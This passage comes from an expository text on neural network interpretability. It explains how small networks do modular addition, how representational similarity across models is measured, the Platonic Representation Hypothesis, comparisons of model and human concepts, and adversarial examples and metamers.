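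The two readings are closer than the word "refuted" suggests. Each 1 in the grid means that the rearrangement belongs to one of these cosets, so the number of books that a candidate puts in the right place equals the number of cosets of this kind that it shares with the right answer. Odd and even rearrangements also form two cosets. If the coset reading were correct, the scores could still follow the formulas that Chughtai and colleagues found, and researchers could still recover the combined matrix from the hidden units.

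The readings differ about how the network gets from the two inputs to the combined rearrangement. In one account, it multiplies the entries of two matrices, while in the other, its hidden units respond to the cosets that *a* and *b* belong to. Even a close fit to the scores cannot decide between them, but a researcher could test the coset account by replacing *a* with another rearrangement in the same coset. If a unit responds only to the coset, the replacement should give it the same input as *a* did.

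### Testing an explanation by what it can prove

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) sought a single account of such networks. They described a structure they call the ρ-set circuit, after the usual symbol for a group representation, and wrote compact proofs about the networks. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than running the network on every input.

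Suppose, for example, someone claims that a network trained to add *a* and *b* modulo 113 scores each candidate answer *c* with a sum of five waves in *a* + *b* − *c*, with an error of at most ε. The wave sum gives the right answer the same score for every *a* and *b*, and there are only 112 wrong answers to compare with it. If the right answer's wave score exceeds each of the others by more than 2ε, the network must be correct on all 12,769 pairs. The proof has to derive ε from the weights, and anything the explanation leaves out makes ε larger, so a vague explanation guarantees little even if it sounds plausible.

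This standard is stricter than variance explained, which is only an average. But a weak guarantee does not refute an explanation, since someone may prove a stronger one from the same description. Two correct descriptions might also support equally strong guarantees, so proofs are better at showing how much of a network's performance an explanation accounts for than at ruling out other explanations.

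### When a disagreement is about the network

When two teams disagree about a network, it helps to look for a measurement on which their accounts predict different results. The clock and pizza formulas predicted different errors once the network had only one circle, so researchers could test them. The claim that ordinary attention produces a pure clock was also testable, and it failed when others examined the same network's hidden units. If two teams cannot name any such measurement, they probably have two descriptions of one computation and can use whichever is easier.

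Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" also depends on the level of detail. All the networks in these studies add correctly, so at the coarsest level they all do the same thing, while at the finest level no two have the same weights. McCracken and colleagues' abstract procedure may be enough for someone who wants to know whether knowledge of one network will carry over to another, but predicting which pairs of numbers a damaged network will add incorrectly requires the extra factor in the pizza formula.

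### Addition in language models

Some evidence suggests that large language models add in a related way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines a circle with a steady climb, like a spiral staircase. The climb is useful because ordinary addition, unlike addition on a clock, must distinguish 3 from 103.

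Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the helix plays a strong causal role when the models add and subtract, and some role in multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic. They propose that the models use a form of the clock, combining the helices for *a* and *b* into a helix for *a* + *b* and then producing the answer from it. They modelled the outputs of important parts of the networks in terms of these helices and checked their account with interventions.

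Work on small networks had shown that a network might store numbers as angles, which made the helix easier to recognise. The finding is therefore theory-laden, but the theory did not guarantee the result, because the interventions could have had no effect. The helix is also better supported than the "clock" account of how the models use it. In small networks, the circles survived every later re-examination, but the account of how the networks combined them did not. A later study could also confirm the helix but find that the models combine two helices in some other way.

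Small networks are a weaker guide to what else a language model contains. They are trained on a single task with an exact answer, and mathematicians had long since developed the concepts needed to describe their solutions. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more and larger circuits, and that even their one-layer network took a lot of manual work to analyse. Most of what a language model does has no formula for the right answer, and a researcher who finds a list like 0, 35, 43, 70 and 78 may not have a theory that arranges it in a circle.

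## Whether separately trained networks agree

Researchers worked out how small networks add by reverse-engineering them one at a time, which is far too slow for networks with thousands of units in every layer. A quicker way to test whether two large networks have learned the same concepts is to run both on the same inputs and compare their activations. But their units don't correspond. Training starts from random weights, so a unit that responds to dogs' faces might be number 12 in one network and number 305 in another. The second network might also spread the same information over several units.

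### Matching units

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a network much like AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 per cent. For each unit in one network, the team looked for the unit in the same layer of another whose activations rose and fell most closely with its own. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst had about 0.3. The networks therefore shared a core of features, but each also had some that no single unit in the other reproduced.

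Some matches became much worse when each unit could have only one partner. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six units to cover the variety of human faces and another only five, which would leave the sixth without a partner even though both networks represent faces. Correlations between single units can also be low when two networks spread the same information over different numbers of units. Suppose one network tracks how furry an animal looks with a single unit, while another spreads that quantity evenly over 100 units that mostly respond to other things. Each of the 100 might have a correlation of only 0.1 with the single unit, but together they could contain the quantity in full.

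In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues, who studied vision networks, conjectured that analogous features form in different networks, and called this universality. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested the idea on five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They compared every pair of neurons across the models over 100 million tokens and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another model.

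The threshold for counting a neuron as universal was high. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study that used the same method, researchers first mix the other model's units at random to measure how well a neuron matches directions with no special role. The neuron counts as universal if its correlation with its partner exceeds this baseline by more than 0.5. If the baseline is 0.2, for example, the correlation must be above 0.7.

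The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations, so researchers who concentrate on neurons that recur across models will study a sample that is unusually easy to interpret. The other 95 to 99 per cent may hold the same information in each model, but divided differently among the neurons. Sparse autoencoders could in principle undo such differences, but Paulo and Belrose found that the autoencoders' own features also vary with the random seed.

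### Comparing tables of similarities

Another approach ignores individual units. Researchers give both networks the same 1,000 inputs and make a table for each network of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. The two tables are the same size however many units the networks have, and rotating a network's activations leaves its table unchanged. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the distances in each table and correlates the two rankings. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities themselves:

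CKA = Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²),

where *K*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of inputs *i* and *j* in one network and *L*ᵢⱼ their similarity in the other, after centring both tables. A score of 1 means that the tables match except for scale.

A few large directions can dominate CKA because it squares the similarities. Suppose the activations of two networks share one direction with a variance of 10. Each network also has 20 other directions with a variance of 1 each, which are unrelated to those in the other network. The shared direction accounts for 10/30, or a third, of each network's variance. But it contributes 10² = 100 to each network's sum of squares, while the other 20 directions together contribute 20, so CKA is 100/120, or 0.83. Reading this score as 83 per cent agreement would overlook the two-thirds of each network's variance that is unrelated to the other's.

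### Counting shared neighbours

The third kind of measure depends only on which inputs are closest together. For each input, a researcher finds the *k* other inputs with activations most similar to its own in each network, counts how many appear on both lists and divides by *k*. The average over all inputs is the mutual nearest-neighbour score.

With 1,000 items, each item has 999 possible neighbours, and each network lists 10 of them. If the networks were unrelated, each neighbour in one list would have a 10/999 chance of appearing in the other. The two lists would share 0.1 neighbours on average, giving a score of about 0.01. Identical lists would score 1. A score of 0.16 means that the lists share an average of 1.6 neighbours out of 10, which is about sixteen times the chance level, but more than eight still differ.

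Two networks can score 0.16 with very little in common. Suppose the 1,000 items fall into 16 equal categories, such as birds, buildings and portraits, and that both networks place each item closest to others in its category but order those items in unrelated ways. Each item then shares its category with about 61.5 other items, and the expected score is 10/61.5, or about 0.16.

If the researcher used a million items from the same 16 categories, each item would share its category with about 62,500 others. The score for ten neighbours would fall to 0.00016, though the networks had not changed. With 10,000 neighbours instead of ten, it would return to 0.16. A score therefore means little without the number of items and the number of neighbours.

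### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks trained on different data, for different goals and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that an ideal reality lies behind what people perceive. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more of a standard set of tasks had representations more similar to one another than weaker models did.

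Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using images and captions from Wikipedia. They ran the images through the vision models and the captions through the language models, then counted how many nearest neighbours each pair of models shared. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. However, the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

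"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three reasons why networks converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves networks less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which may stop large ones from using their extra capacity to differ in complicated ways.

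Huh and colleagues also proved that certain learners would converge in an idealised world. These learners represent two things as similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance would predict. If forks appear in 1 per cent of all scenes but in 20 per cent of scenes with a plate, the similarity of "fork" and "plate" is log(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0, plus a constant. If every event had exactly one image and one description, a learner trained on images and one trained on text would find the same frequencies and so learn the same similarities.

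Real images and descriptions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that no description fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and that it's hard to photograph a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that networks can converge only as far as their inputs carry the same information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought language and vision models closer together.

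### Correcting for the size of the network

Similarity scores can rise with the size of a network for reasons unrelated to what it has learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two. One is width. If a researcher shuffles the captions so that images no longer go with their own descriptions, the average CKA is

√(*D*₁*D*₂) / (*n* − 1),

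in the version given by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Here *n* is the number of inputs and each *D* is a network's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which its activations spread. With 1,000 inputs, two networks with an effective dimension of 100 would score about 0.10 on shuffled data, and two with an effective dimension of 400 would score 0.40.

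The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the inputs many times and repeating the whole comparison each time, including the choice of the best layers. They then took a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded, and replaced the raw score *s* with (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if that was negative. If a small model scores 0.46 with a threshold of 0.10 and a large one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40, their calibrated scores are 0.40 and 0.25, so the smaller model now scores higher.

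Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data. CKA's correlation with the language models' ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85, because the chance level for that measure depends on the number of neighbours and items, not on the size of the network. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

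Shi and colleagues have since challenged the negative half of this conclusion. When the best match over all layers is calibrated, the layers with the highest effective dimension determine the threshold for the rest. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, while in the Pythia family it hardly changed it. When they instead compared networks at a fixed depth, calibration preserved the direction of CKA's trend in all four families they tested.

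This result is also fragile. Two of the model families included only three sizes each, and in a third, scaling the activations differently reversed the trends in both CKA and shared neighbours. Shi and colleagues say that global convergence remains an open question, and their results support that view.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes a different case that networks agree on more than which inputs are neighbours. According to Shi and colleagues, it compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using links with the shortest possible total length, and finds that these trees are converging too. But in the models Shi and colleagues examined, about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the result for neighbours.

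### Coarse and fine agreement

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it acknowledges that similarity measures are inconsistent. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest evidence against convergence. When the set of items searched for neighbours grew from 1,024 to 15 million, the similarity score between a vision model and a language model, based on ten neighbours, fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

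That is still thousands of times the chance level, but it may not reflect fine agreement, because most of the matches that Koepke and colleagues inspected in the larger sets were near-duplicate images their filter had missed. When they let the number of neighbours grow to 1 per cent of the items, the score stayed stable, as it does in the example with 16 categories. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of input kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets, so such a steep fall isn't inevitable.

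The tendency of better language models to agree more with the vision model also depended on coarse comparisons. Among a million items, better language models no longer shared more of each item's ten nearest neighbours with the vision model, but the trend returned when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of items. Even with 1,024 items, recent language models that did better on reasoning tests didn't continue the rise in agreement that Huh and colleagues had reported.

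Koepke and colleagues also found a real case in which three directions dominated CKA, carrying 80 per cent of its weight on ImageNet photographs with long captions. With only those three, the RSA score between vision and language was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as the researchers added the rest. The remaining directions matched across models of the same kind, so they weren't noise.

Agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, well short of the longest ones tested. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model arrange fine detail differently. Their evidence supports this for current models, but even a 500-word caption omits much of what a photograph contains, and those omissions might explain some of the gap.

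Shi and colleagues found a similar decline on a different set of photographs and attributed it to a change of scale. With more items, each item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the same measure tests finer distinctions. Networks that have more of their training in common agree on finer distinctions. On Shi and colleagues' figures, each tenfold increase in the number of images would reduce the score to about 27 per cent of its previous value for vision and language models, 62 per cent for pairs of vision models, and 98 per cent for Pythia models that differ only in their seed.

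### Translating without paired examples

Another test of agreement is whether one network's vectors can be translated into another's. If a researcher has the vectors for thousands of sentences in both networks, she can fit a translation to these pairs. A flexible enough translation may succeed even if the two arrangements differ a good deal. The test is harder if she doesn't know which vectors go together. She must then rely on the shapes of the two collections alone, as if matching two maps of a country with all the names removed.

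In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues reported that such translation was possible. They used cycle consistency, which requires a vector translated into the other network's space and back to end up where it started. They called the result the strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Representing Beauty* (2025) explains that they chose this name because the result implies that the overall geometries of two spaces share enough information for translation, which agreement about neighbours alone does not imply.

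Cycle consistency doesn't show that a translation is correct. If the translation turned every cat into a dog and the reverse translation turned every dog back into a cat, each vector would still return to its starting point. Researchers therefore need to check the translation against known pairs kept out of training. A translation that passes this check is better evidence of shared large-scale structure than a high CKA score. Koepke and colleagues object that demonstrations of this general kind come from restricted settings and don't extend to large collections of real images and text. If both networks learned from human text, a successful translation also doesn't show whether the shared structure comes from the world or from the way people write about it.

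### What networks share besides the world

Huh and colleagues argue that networks converge because their data all describe the same world, but the networks have much else in common. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and many are transformers trained with similar methods. Image models learn largely from photographs that people thought worth taking. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and that a design's success can depend on how well it suits the available hardware.

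Architecture alone can produce a high score. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Shuffling the inputs may not correct for this, because similar inputs can produce similar activations even in an untrained network. Two untrained networks may therefore score well above chance. A fair comparison needs untrained copies of the networks as well as shuffled inputs. Heap and colleagues used untrained networks in a similar way to test SAE labels. Trained networks could still share a different structure from the one that random weights preserve, so the result doesn't show that training adds nothing.

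Whether networks agree also depends on the training procedure. Shi and colleagues studied a simple network that compresses an input *x* with weights *E* and rebuilds it with weights *W*, so its output is *WEx*. Replacing *E* with *VE* and *W* with *WV*⁻¹, where *V* is any invertible matrix, leaves the output unchanged because *V*⁻¹ and *V* cancel, but it can greatly change the distances between the compressed vectors. More data can't determine which version the network learns, since all of them make the same predictions.

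When the team trained pairs of these networks by plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any sample size agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA. When the team added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and kept the world that produced the data the same, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards.

More realistic networks may be less sensitive to weight decay. In a follow-up with image classifiers, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours after training on 250,000 images without it. The team had not predicted this. Still, many laboratories use weight decay as a standard setting, and it could account for some of the agreement in distances between their models.

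### Agreement among networks and agreement with people

Even if two networks agree in fine detail because they learned from the same world, people may not have the same concepts. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish how widely networks share a representation from whether people can understand it. The networks that learned modular addition are a mild example, since hundreds of them shared a method that people don't use.

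Two networks could also share a distinction that nobody has a concept for. Suppose photographs from certain cameras contain a faint statistical trace, and those cameras are popular with wildlife photographers. Two image classifiers might both use the trace to tell wild animals from pets. A researcher who found a matching unit in each network might label both units "wild animal" and take the match as confirmation of the label. The match would be evidence that the unit wasn't an accident of one training run, but it wouldn't be evidence that the label is correct.

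Similarity scores can't expose this kind of mistake, because they summarise whole tables without identifying particular concepts. They also depend on the inputs. ImageNet's photographs are sorted into categories that people chose, so the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues found there is largely agreement about such categories. If every photograph came from the same camera, the two networks' use of the trace could not affect the score. Researchers' concepts therefore also enter the result through the choice of inputs, even though the formulas contain no labels.

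*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes how a change in design made image classifiers less sensitive to tiny changes in a picture and made their concepts more like human ones. Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. To make such a classifier mistake a cloud for a mountain, an attacker had to add a dark outline and turn the white of the cloud into snow, changes that also make the picture look more like a mountain to people. The design therefore affected how human the concepts were, as did the photographs.

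Agreement between networks makes a representation more likely to be familiar to people only if there is a separate reason to think that people share whatever caused the agreement. Training on human text often provides such a reason. For networks trained on other data, the argument has to be that networks and people represent the same world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more cautious reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models may be converging on a shared statistical model of the structure that generates their observations. For photographs, that structure includes the camera and the photographer as well as the scene.

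### An experiment that changes the world

An experiment would have to vary both the world's structure and the networks' training to separate their effects on agreement. Researchers could simulate two worlds that look alike in any single frame. In one, patches of colour belong to solid objects and move together, while in the other each patch drifts independently. They would train networks in each world with different architectures, goals and sensors, such as a camera and a sonar, and without human text, labels or photographs. They would then compare the networks on new scenes, using shuffled inputs and untrained copies as baselines.

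If networks of every design grouped patches into objects in the first world and none did in the second, the grouping would come from the world. If they all grouped patches into objects in both worlds, the grouping would come from something in their design or training. If only some designs produced the grouping in the first world, the representation would be convergent but not natural. Interventions could then show whether the networks used the grouping.

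Shi and colleagues ran a very small test of this kind, using an artificial world of 256 inputs whose true similarities they knew. They trained learners with two different goals and compared how the learners ranked the distances between eight of the inputs. With up to about 270 million examples, none of the 96 pairs of learners agreed completely on the ranking. With about 17 billion, 94 pairs did, and the ranking they shared came from the artificial world. The distances themselves still differed because of the training goals.

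Larger tests could use networks that predict how an action will change a scene. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) has already applied the neighbour measure to such networks. A simulation would still test only the regularities its designers had thought to include. Researchers could look for other regularities by leaving cameras, microphones and radar running at the same sites, training a separate network on each kind of recording, and examining what the networks share before anyone labels the scenes.

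## Whether networks agree with people

Researchers cannot read a person's activations as they can a network's, so they usually compare the two by giving both the same task. Networks and people broadly agree on everyday pictures and words, but they agree much less on inputs designed to expose differences.

### The odd-one-out task

In one common task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022), a paper on analysing such choices, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. The third object sets the context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since tomatoes and milk are both food, but they might not if the third object is wine, which has more in common with milk.

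The largest studies use 1,854 objects from THINGS, a database of object photographs. These objects form about 1.06 billion possible groups of three, and online workers have made 4.7 million choices, or about 0.44 per cent of that number.

To find out what the choices depend on, researchers give each object a list of weights, one for each of several unnamed dimensions. No weight can be negative. The similarity of objects *i* and *j* is

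*s*ᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢ₁*w*ⱼ₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*w*ⱼ₂ + …,

and the probability of pairing *i* with *j*, which leaves *k* as the odd one out, is

exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / (exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ)).

Suppose there are two dimensions, one for manufactured things and one for colourful things. The weights are (1.5, 0) for the suit, (0, 2) for the flamingo and (1.5, 0.5) for the car. The similarity is 2.25 between the suit and the car, 1 between the flamingo and the car, and 0 between the suit and the flamingo. The formula gives a 72 per cent chance that the flamingo is the odd one out.

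A computer starts with random weights and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, while keeping most weights close to zero. Researchers then look at the objects with the largest weights on each dimension and try to name the dimension, much as they label SAE features. They chose sparse, non-negative weights partly because these make dimensions easier to interpret, so when people can name the dimensions, that is partly due to the method.

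### Which dimensions people could name

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected about 4.7 million choices from each of two models for *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures of them. The team kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the number earlier work had found in people.

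These dimensions predicted 56.7 per cent of ChatGPT's choices on new triplets and 63.4 per cent of Gemini's, and the human dimensions predicted 64.1 per cent of people's choices. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent. Because answers to the same question vary, even perfect dimensions could have predicted only about 65 per cent of choices for ChatGPT, 74 per cent for Gemini and 67 per cent for people. These figures measure how well each set of dimensions summarises the choices it came from, not how often the models chose as people did. On agreement with people, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that language models' representations predicted people's choices less well than people's disagreements with one another would allow.

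Du and colleagues labelled the models' dimensions with terms such as "animal-related" and "food-related". They acknowledge that each dimension combines several attributes and that they gave only one interpretation of each. Both models and people had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. Only people had dimensions for white, red, black, and tubular or spherical shapes. Only the models had separate dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock. Du and colleagues point out that people can tell vegetables from nuts but may group both under food when they judge similarity.

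Colours and simple shapes were less prominent in Gemini's choices even though it saw the pictures, so a lack of visual input cannot fully explain the missing colours. A lack of sensory experience might still contribute. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared language models with people on about 4,442 word meanings and found that the models did not recover the features tied to the senses and movement.

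*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) studied VGG-16, an image classifier. From each group of three pictures, the researchers paired the two with the most similar activations in the network's next-to-last layer and counted the third as the odd one out. They did this for 20 million groups and extracted 70 dimensions from the results, compared with 68 from people's choices.

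Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each was visual, semantic or a mixture. A third rater settled disagreements. The nature of five of the 68 human dimensions (7.35 per cent) and six of the network's 70 (8.57 per cent) remained unclear. These unclear dimensions carried 8.02 per cent of the total weight in the network but only 3.83 per cent in people.

The larger difference was that most human dimensions were semantic, such as being related to food, while the network had more visual and mixed ones, such as being green and organic. The same bias appeared in four other networks. It was weaker in CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions.

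### A dimension that resembles "animal"

To check their labels for VGG-16's dimensions, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture contributed to a dimension, generated new pictures that scored highly on it, and edited photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black. The results mostly fitted the labels.

The labels looked less accurate when the team compared the network's dimensions with the most similar human dimensions. On the human dimension for animals, pictures of animals consistently scored highly. On the network's counterpart, some animals scored very low, while cages, mesh and various natural objects scored highly. Cages and mesh may score highly because they often appear in photographs of animals. A researcher who looked only at the top pictures would have labelled this dimension "animal".

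The team also removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the probability of each choice, to see which dimension mattered most. In a sizeable fraction of cases, the network and people made the same choice for different reasons. In the example of the suit, the flamingo and the car, if "dark in colour" replaced "manufactured" with the same weights, the flamingo would still be the odd one out with the same probability. But the choice would no longer depend on what anything was for or how it came to exist.

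Answers can also make a model look more humanlike than its activations do. When Du and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL, an open model that accepts pictures, the similarities they derived from its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, while those they calculated directly from its activations correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, a text-only model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. A dimension extracted from answers therefore summarises behaviour, and does not by itself show that the network represents that dimension internally.

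### The dimensions that networks share

Separately trained networks agree on some dimensions much more than others. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked whether people can recognise the dimensions that networks share. They extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. They then showed online raters the top 64 pictures for each of 1,059 representative dimensions.

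Raters found no common theme in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most shared. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, with an average accuracy of 42 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the other half and 33 per cent for guessing. This is good evidence that the dimensions vision networks share with each other are also, to some extent, shared with people.

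However, how widely a dimension was shared barely correlated (0.01) with how much it contributed to the similarities within a model. The dimensions people could not name were therefore about as important to a network's arrangement of the pictures as those they could name, and a researcher who studied only the widely shared dimensions would miss much of that arrangement.

The raters' failure to find a theme in 64 pictures is weak evidence that a dimension is alien. They had not been trained to recognize the dimension, and a method that assumes non-negative parts could split a familiar representation into several dimensions that make no sense separately, as an SAE with the wrong assumptions could. Mahner, Lam and colleagues also note that their models were mostly built for tasks people find useful and that their pictures showed everyday objects.

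### Categories and their typical members

Two learners can sort things into the same categories and still disagree about what is typical of each. People classify both robins and penguins as birds, for example, but consider robins more typical. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 language models on 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from psychology experiments published in the 1970s.

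The researchers grouped each model's vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, then measured the overlap on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores from each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

The team then measured how close each item's vector was to its category's vector, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the results with people's ratings of typicality. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best tended to match the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

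These figures show that typicality does not correspond closely to distance from the category's name, but the models may still encode it. Typicality might lie along one direction that contributes little to the overall distance, in which case a probe could find it.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people, at the cost of nuance. They score a set of categories by

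*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + β × (average squared distance from the centre of the category),

where a lower score is better. The first term is the information that an item's category gives about which item it is. For eight animals in two groups of four, it is log₂ 8 − log₂ 4, or one bit. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories did.

Part of this advantage probably comes from how the team made the comparison. The clustering method searches for groups that are compact in a model's own vector space, and the second term of *L* measures that compactness. The people who supplied the human categories were not trying to make such groups. The weak match with typicality is therefore better evidence than the difference in *L* that people and models differ.

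### Patterns that people do not see

Tests on everyday items miss many possible differences between networks and people. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a network's output, test for some of them. In a well-known case, faint noise made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, though people could see no change. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many such errors result from patterns that really do predict the right answer, rather than from malfunctions.

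In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used a training set that looks completely mislabelled to people. They altered a photograph of a dog, for example, very slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat. The photograph still looked like a dog, but they labelled it "cat" in the new training set. After treating all the other photographs in the same way, they trained a new network on this set alone, and it performed well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

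The training set had two versions. In the first, the new labels were random, so what people could see in a picture gave no clue to its label. In the second, the new label depended on the original category, so every picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". If there were ten equally common categories, a network that learned only from what people can see would get about 10 per cent of ordinary photographs right after training on the first version, and almost none after training on the second. A network that does much better than this must have learned from the tiny alterations.

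An artificial example shows how this could happen. The photographs are 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the pixels are divided into two sets, like the light and dark squares of a chessboard. In pictures of cats, the first set is brighter by 0.01 on average and the second is darker by 0.01. In pictures of dogs, it is the other way round. Each pixel also varies randomly and independently by about 0.1. A single pixel would identify the animal only 54 per cent of the time. But if a network adds up the first set and subtracts the second, the result averages +100 for cats and −100 for dogs, with random variation of only about 10. The network would almost never be wrong, although people would see no pattern.

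Changing each pixel by 0.02, far less than it normally varies, is enough to make this network classify a dog as a cat. A second network trained on such altered pictures, labelled "cat", could learn the chessboard pattern and use it to recognise real cats.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set of mainly patterns that survive small alterations. Networks trained on it in the ordinary way were harder to fool. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that ordinary training leads classifiers to use fragile but predictive patterns, even when more obvious ones are available.

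### Features or artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner replied in 2020 that such patterns may be artefacts, and that understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of what artefacts are. The chessboard pattern might come from the texture of cats' fur, or it might come from the cameras that photographed the cats or the software that compressed the pictures. Hanson's microbiologists disagreed in a similar way about whether the body in their stained cell was part of the cell or a product of the staining.

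Accuracy on normal test photographs cannot settle the question, because they usually come from the same source as the training photographs and contain the same artefacts. Researchers would have to take new photographs of cats and dogs with other cameras, in other places, and save them in other formats. If the pattern still distinguished cats from dogs, it would probably be a property of the animals, but if it stopped working while people could still tell the animals apart, it would be an artefact of how the original pictures were made.

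A pattern might also come from the network that processes the pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by fragile features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. A bug in the first network would not help a second network classify unaltered photographs, so the experiment with relabelled pictures shows that bugs cannot be the whole explanation. Some errors may still be bugs, and in January 2026 researchers were working out how to tell the two kinds of error apart.

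If a pattern turns out to be an artefact, a researcher should not describe it as a concept of cats. But the network may still represent and use it, and people may find it just as hard to notice. Buckner's reply therefore bears more on whether networks have discovered something about the world than on whether they use distinctions that people lack. He did not dismiss the possibility of such discoveries. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reports that he also considered what predictive patterns unknown to people might reveal about natural kinds, categories that exist independently of human purposes.

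### Inputs that only the network recognises

An adversarial example is a change to an input that people ignore but that alters the network's output. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues reported on the opposite case, model metamers, which are images or sounds that a network treats as the same as a natural one but that people cannot recognise.

The chessboard network has many metamers. If someone shuffled the pixels within each of the two sets in a picture of a cat, the totals would not change. The network would still classify the picture as a cat, but a person would see only noise. Tests with ordinary photographs would never reveal this, because such photographs do not look like noise.

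Any system that summarises its input must treat some different inputs as the same, so having metamers is not in itself a defect. People, for example, see a suitable mixture of red and green light as yellow and cannot tell it from pure yellow light, though an instrument can. Metamers are evidence that a network differs from people when the network and people discard different information. A network that treats noise as a cat does not use "cat" as people do, even if it has never misclassified a real cat.

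The difference also depends on how people design and train the network. The classifiers that Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan trained on several resolutions at once, described in the previous chapter, are an example. Such training could make the changes needed to fool a network look more meaningful to people, and the chessboard pattern illustrates one possible reason. Halving the resolution by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels cancels the pattern exactly, because every block contains two pixels from each set. A network that also had to classify the smaller picture would need another cue, and an attacker would have to alter that cue as well.

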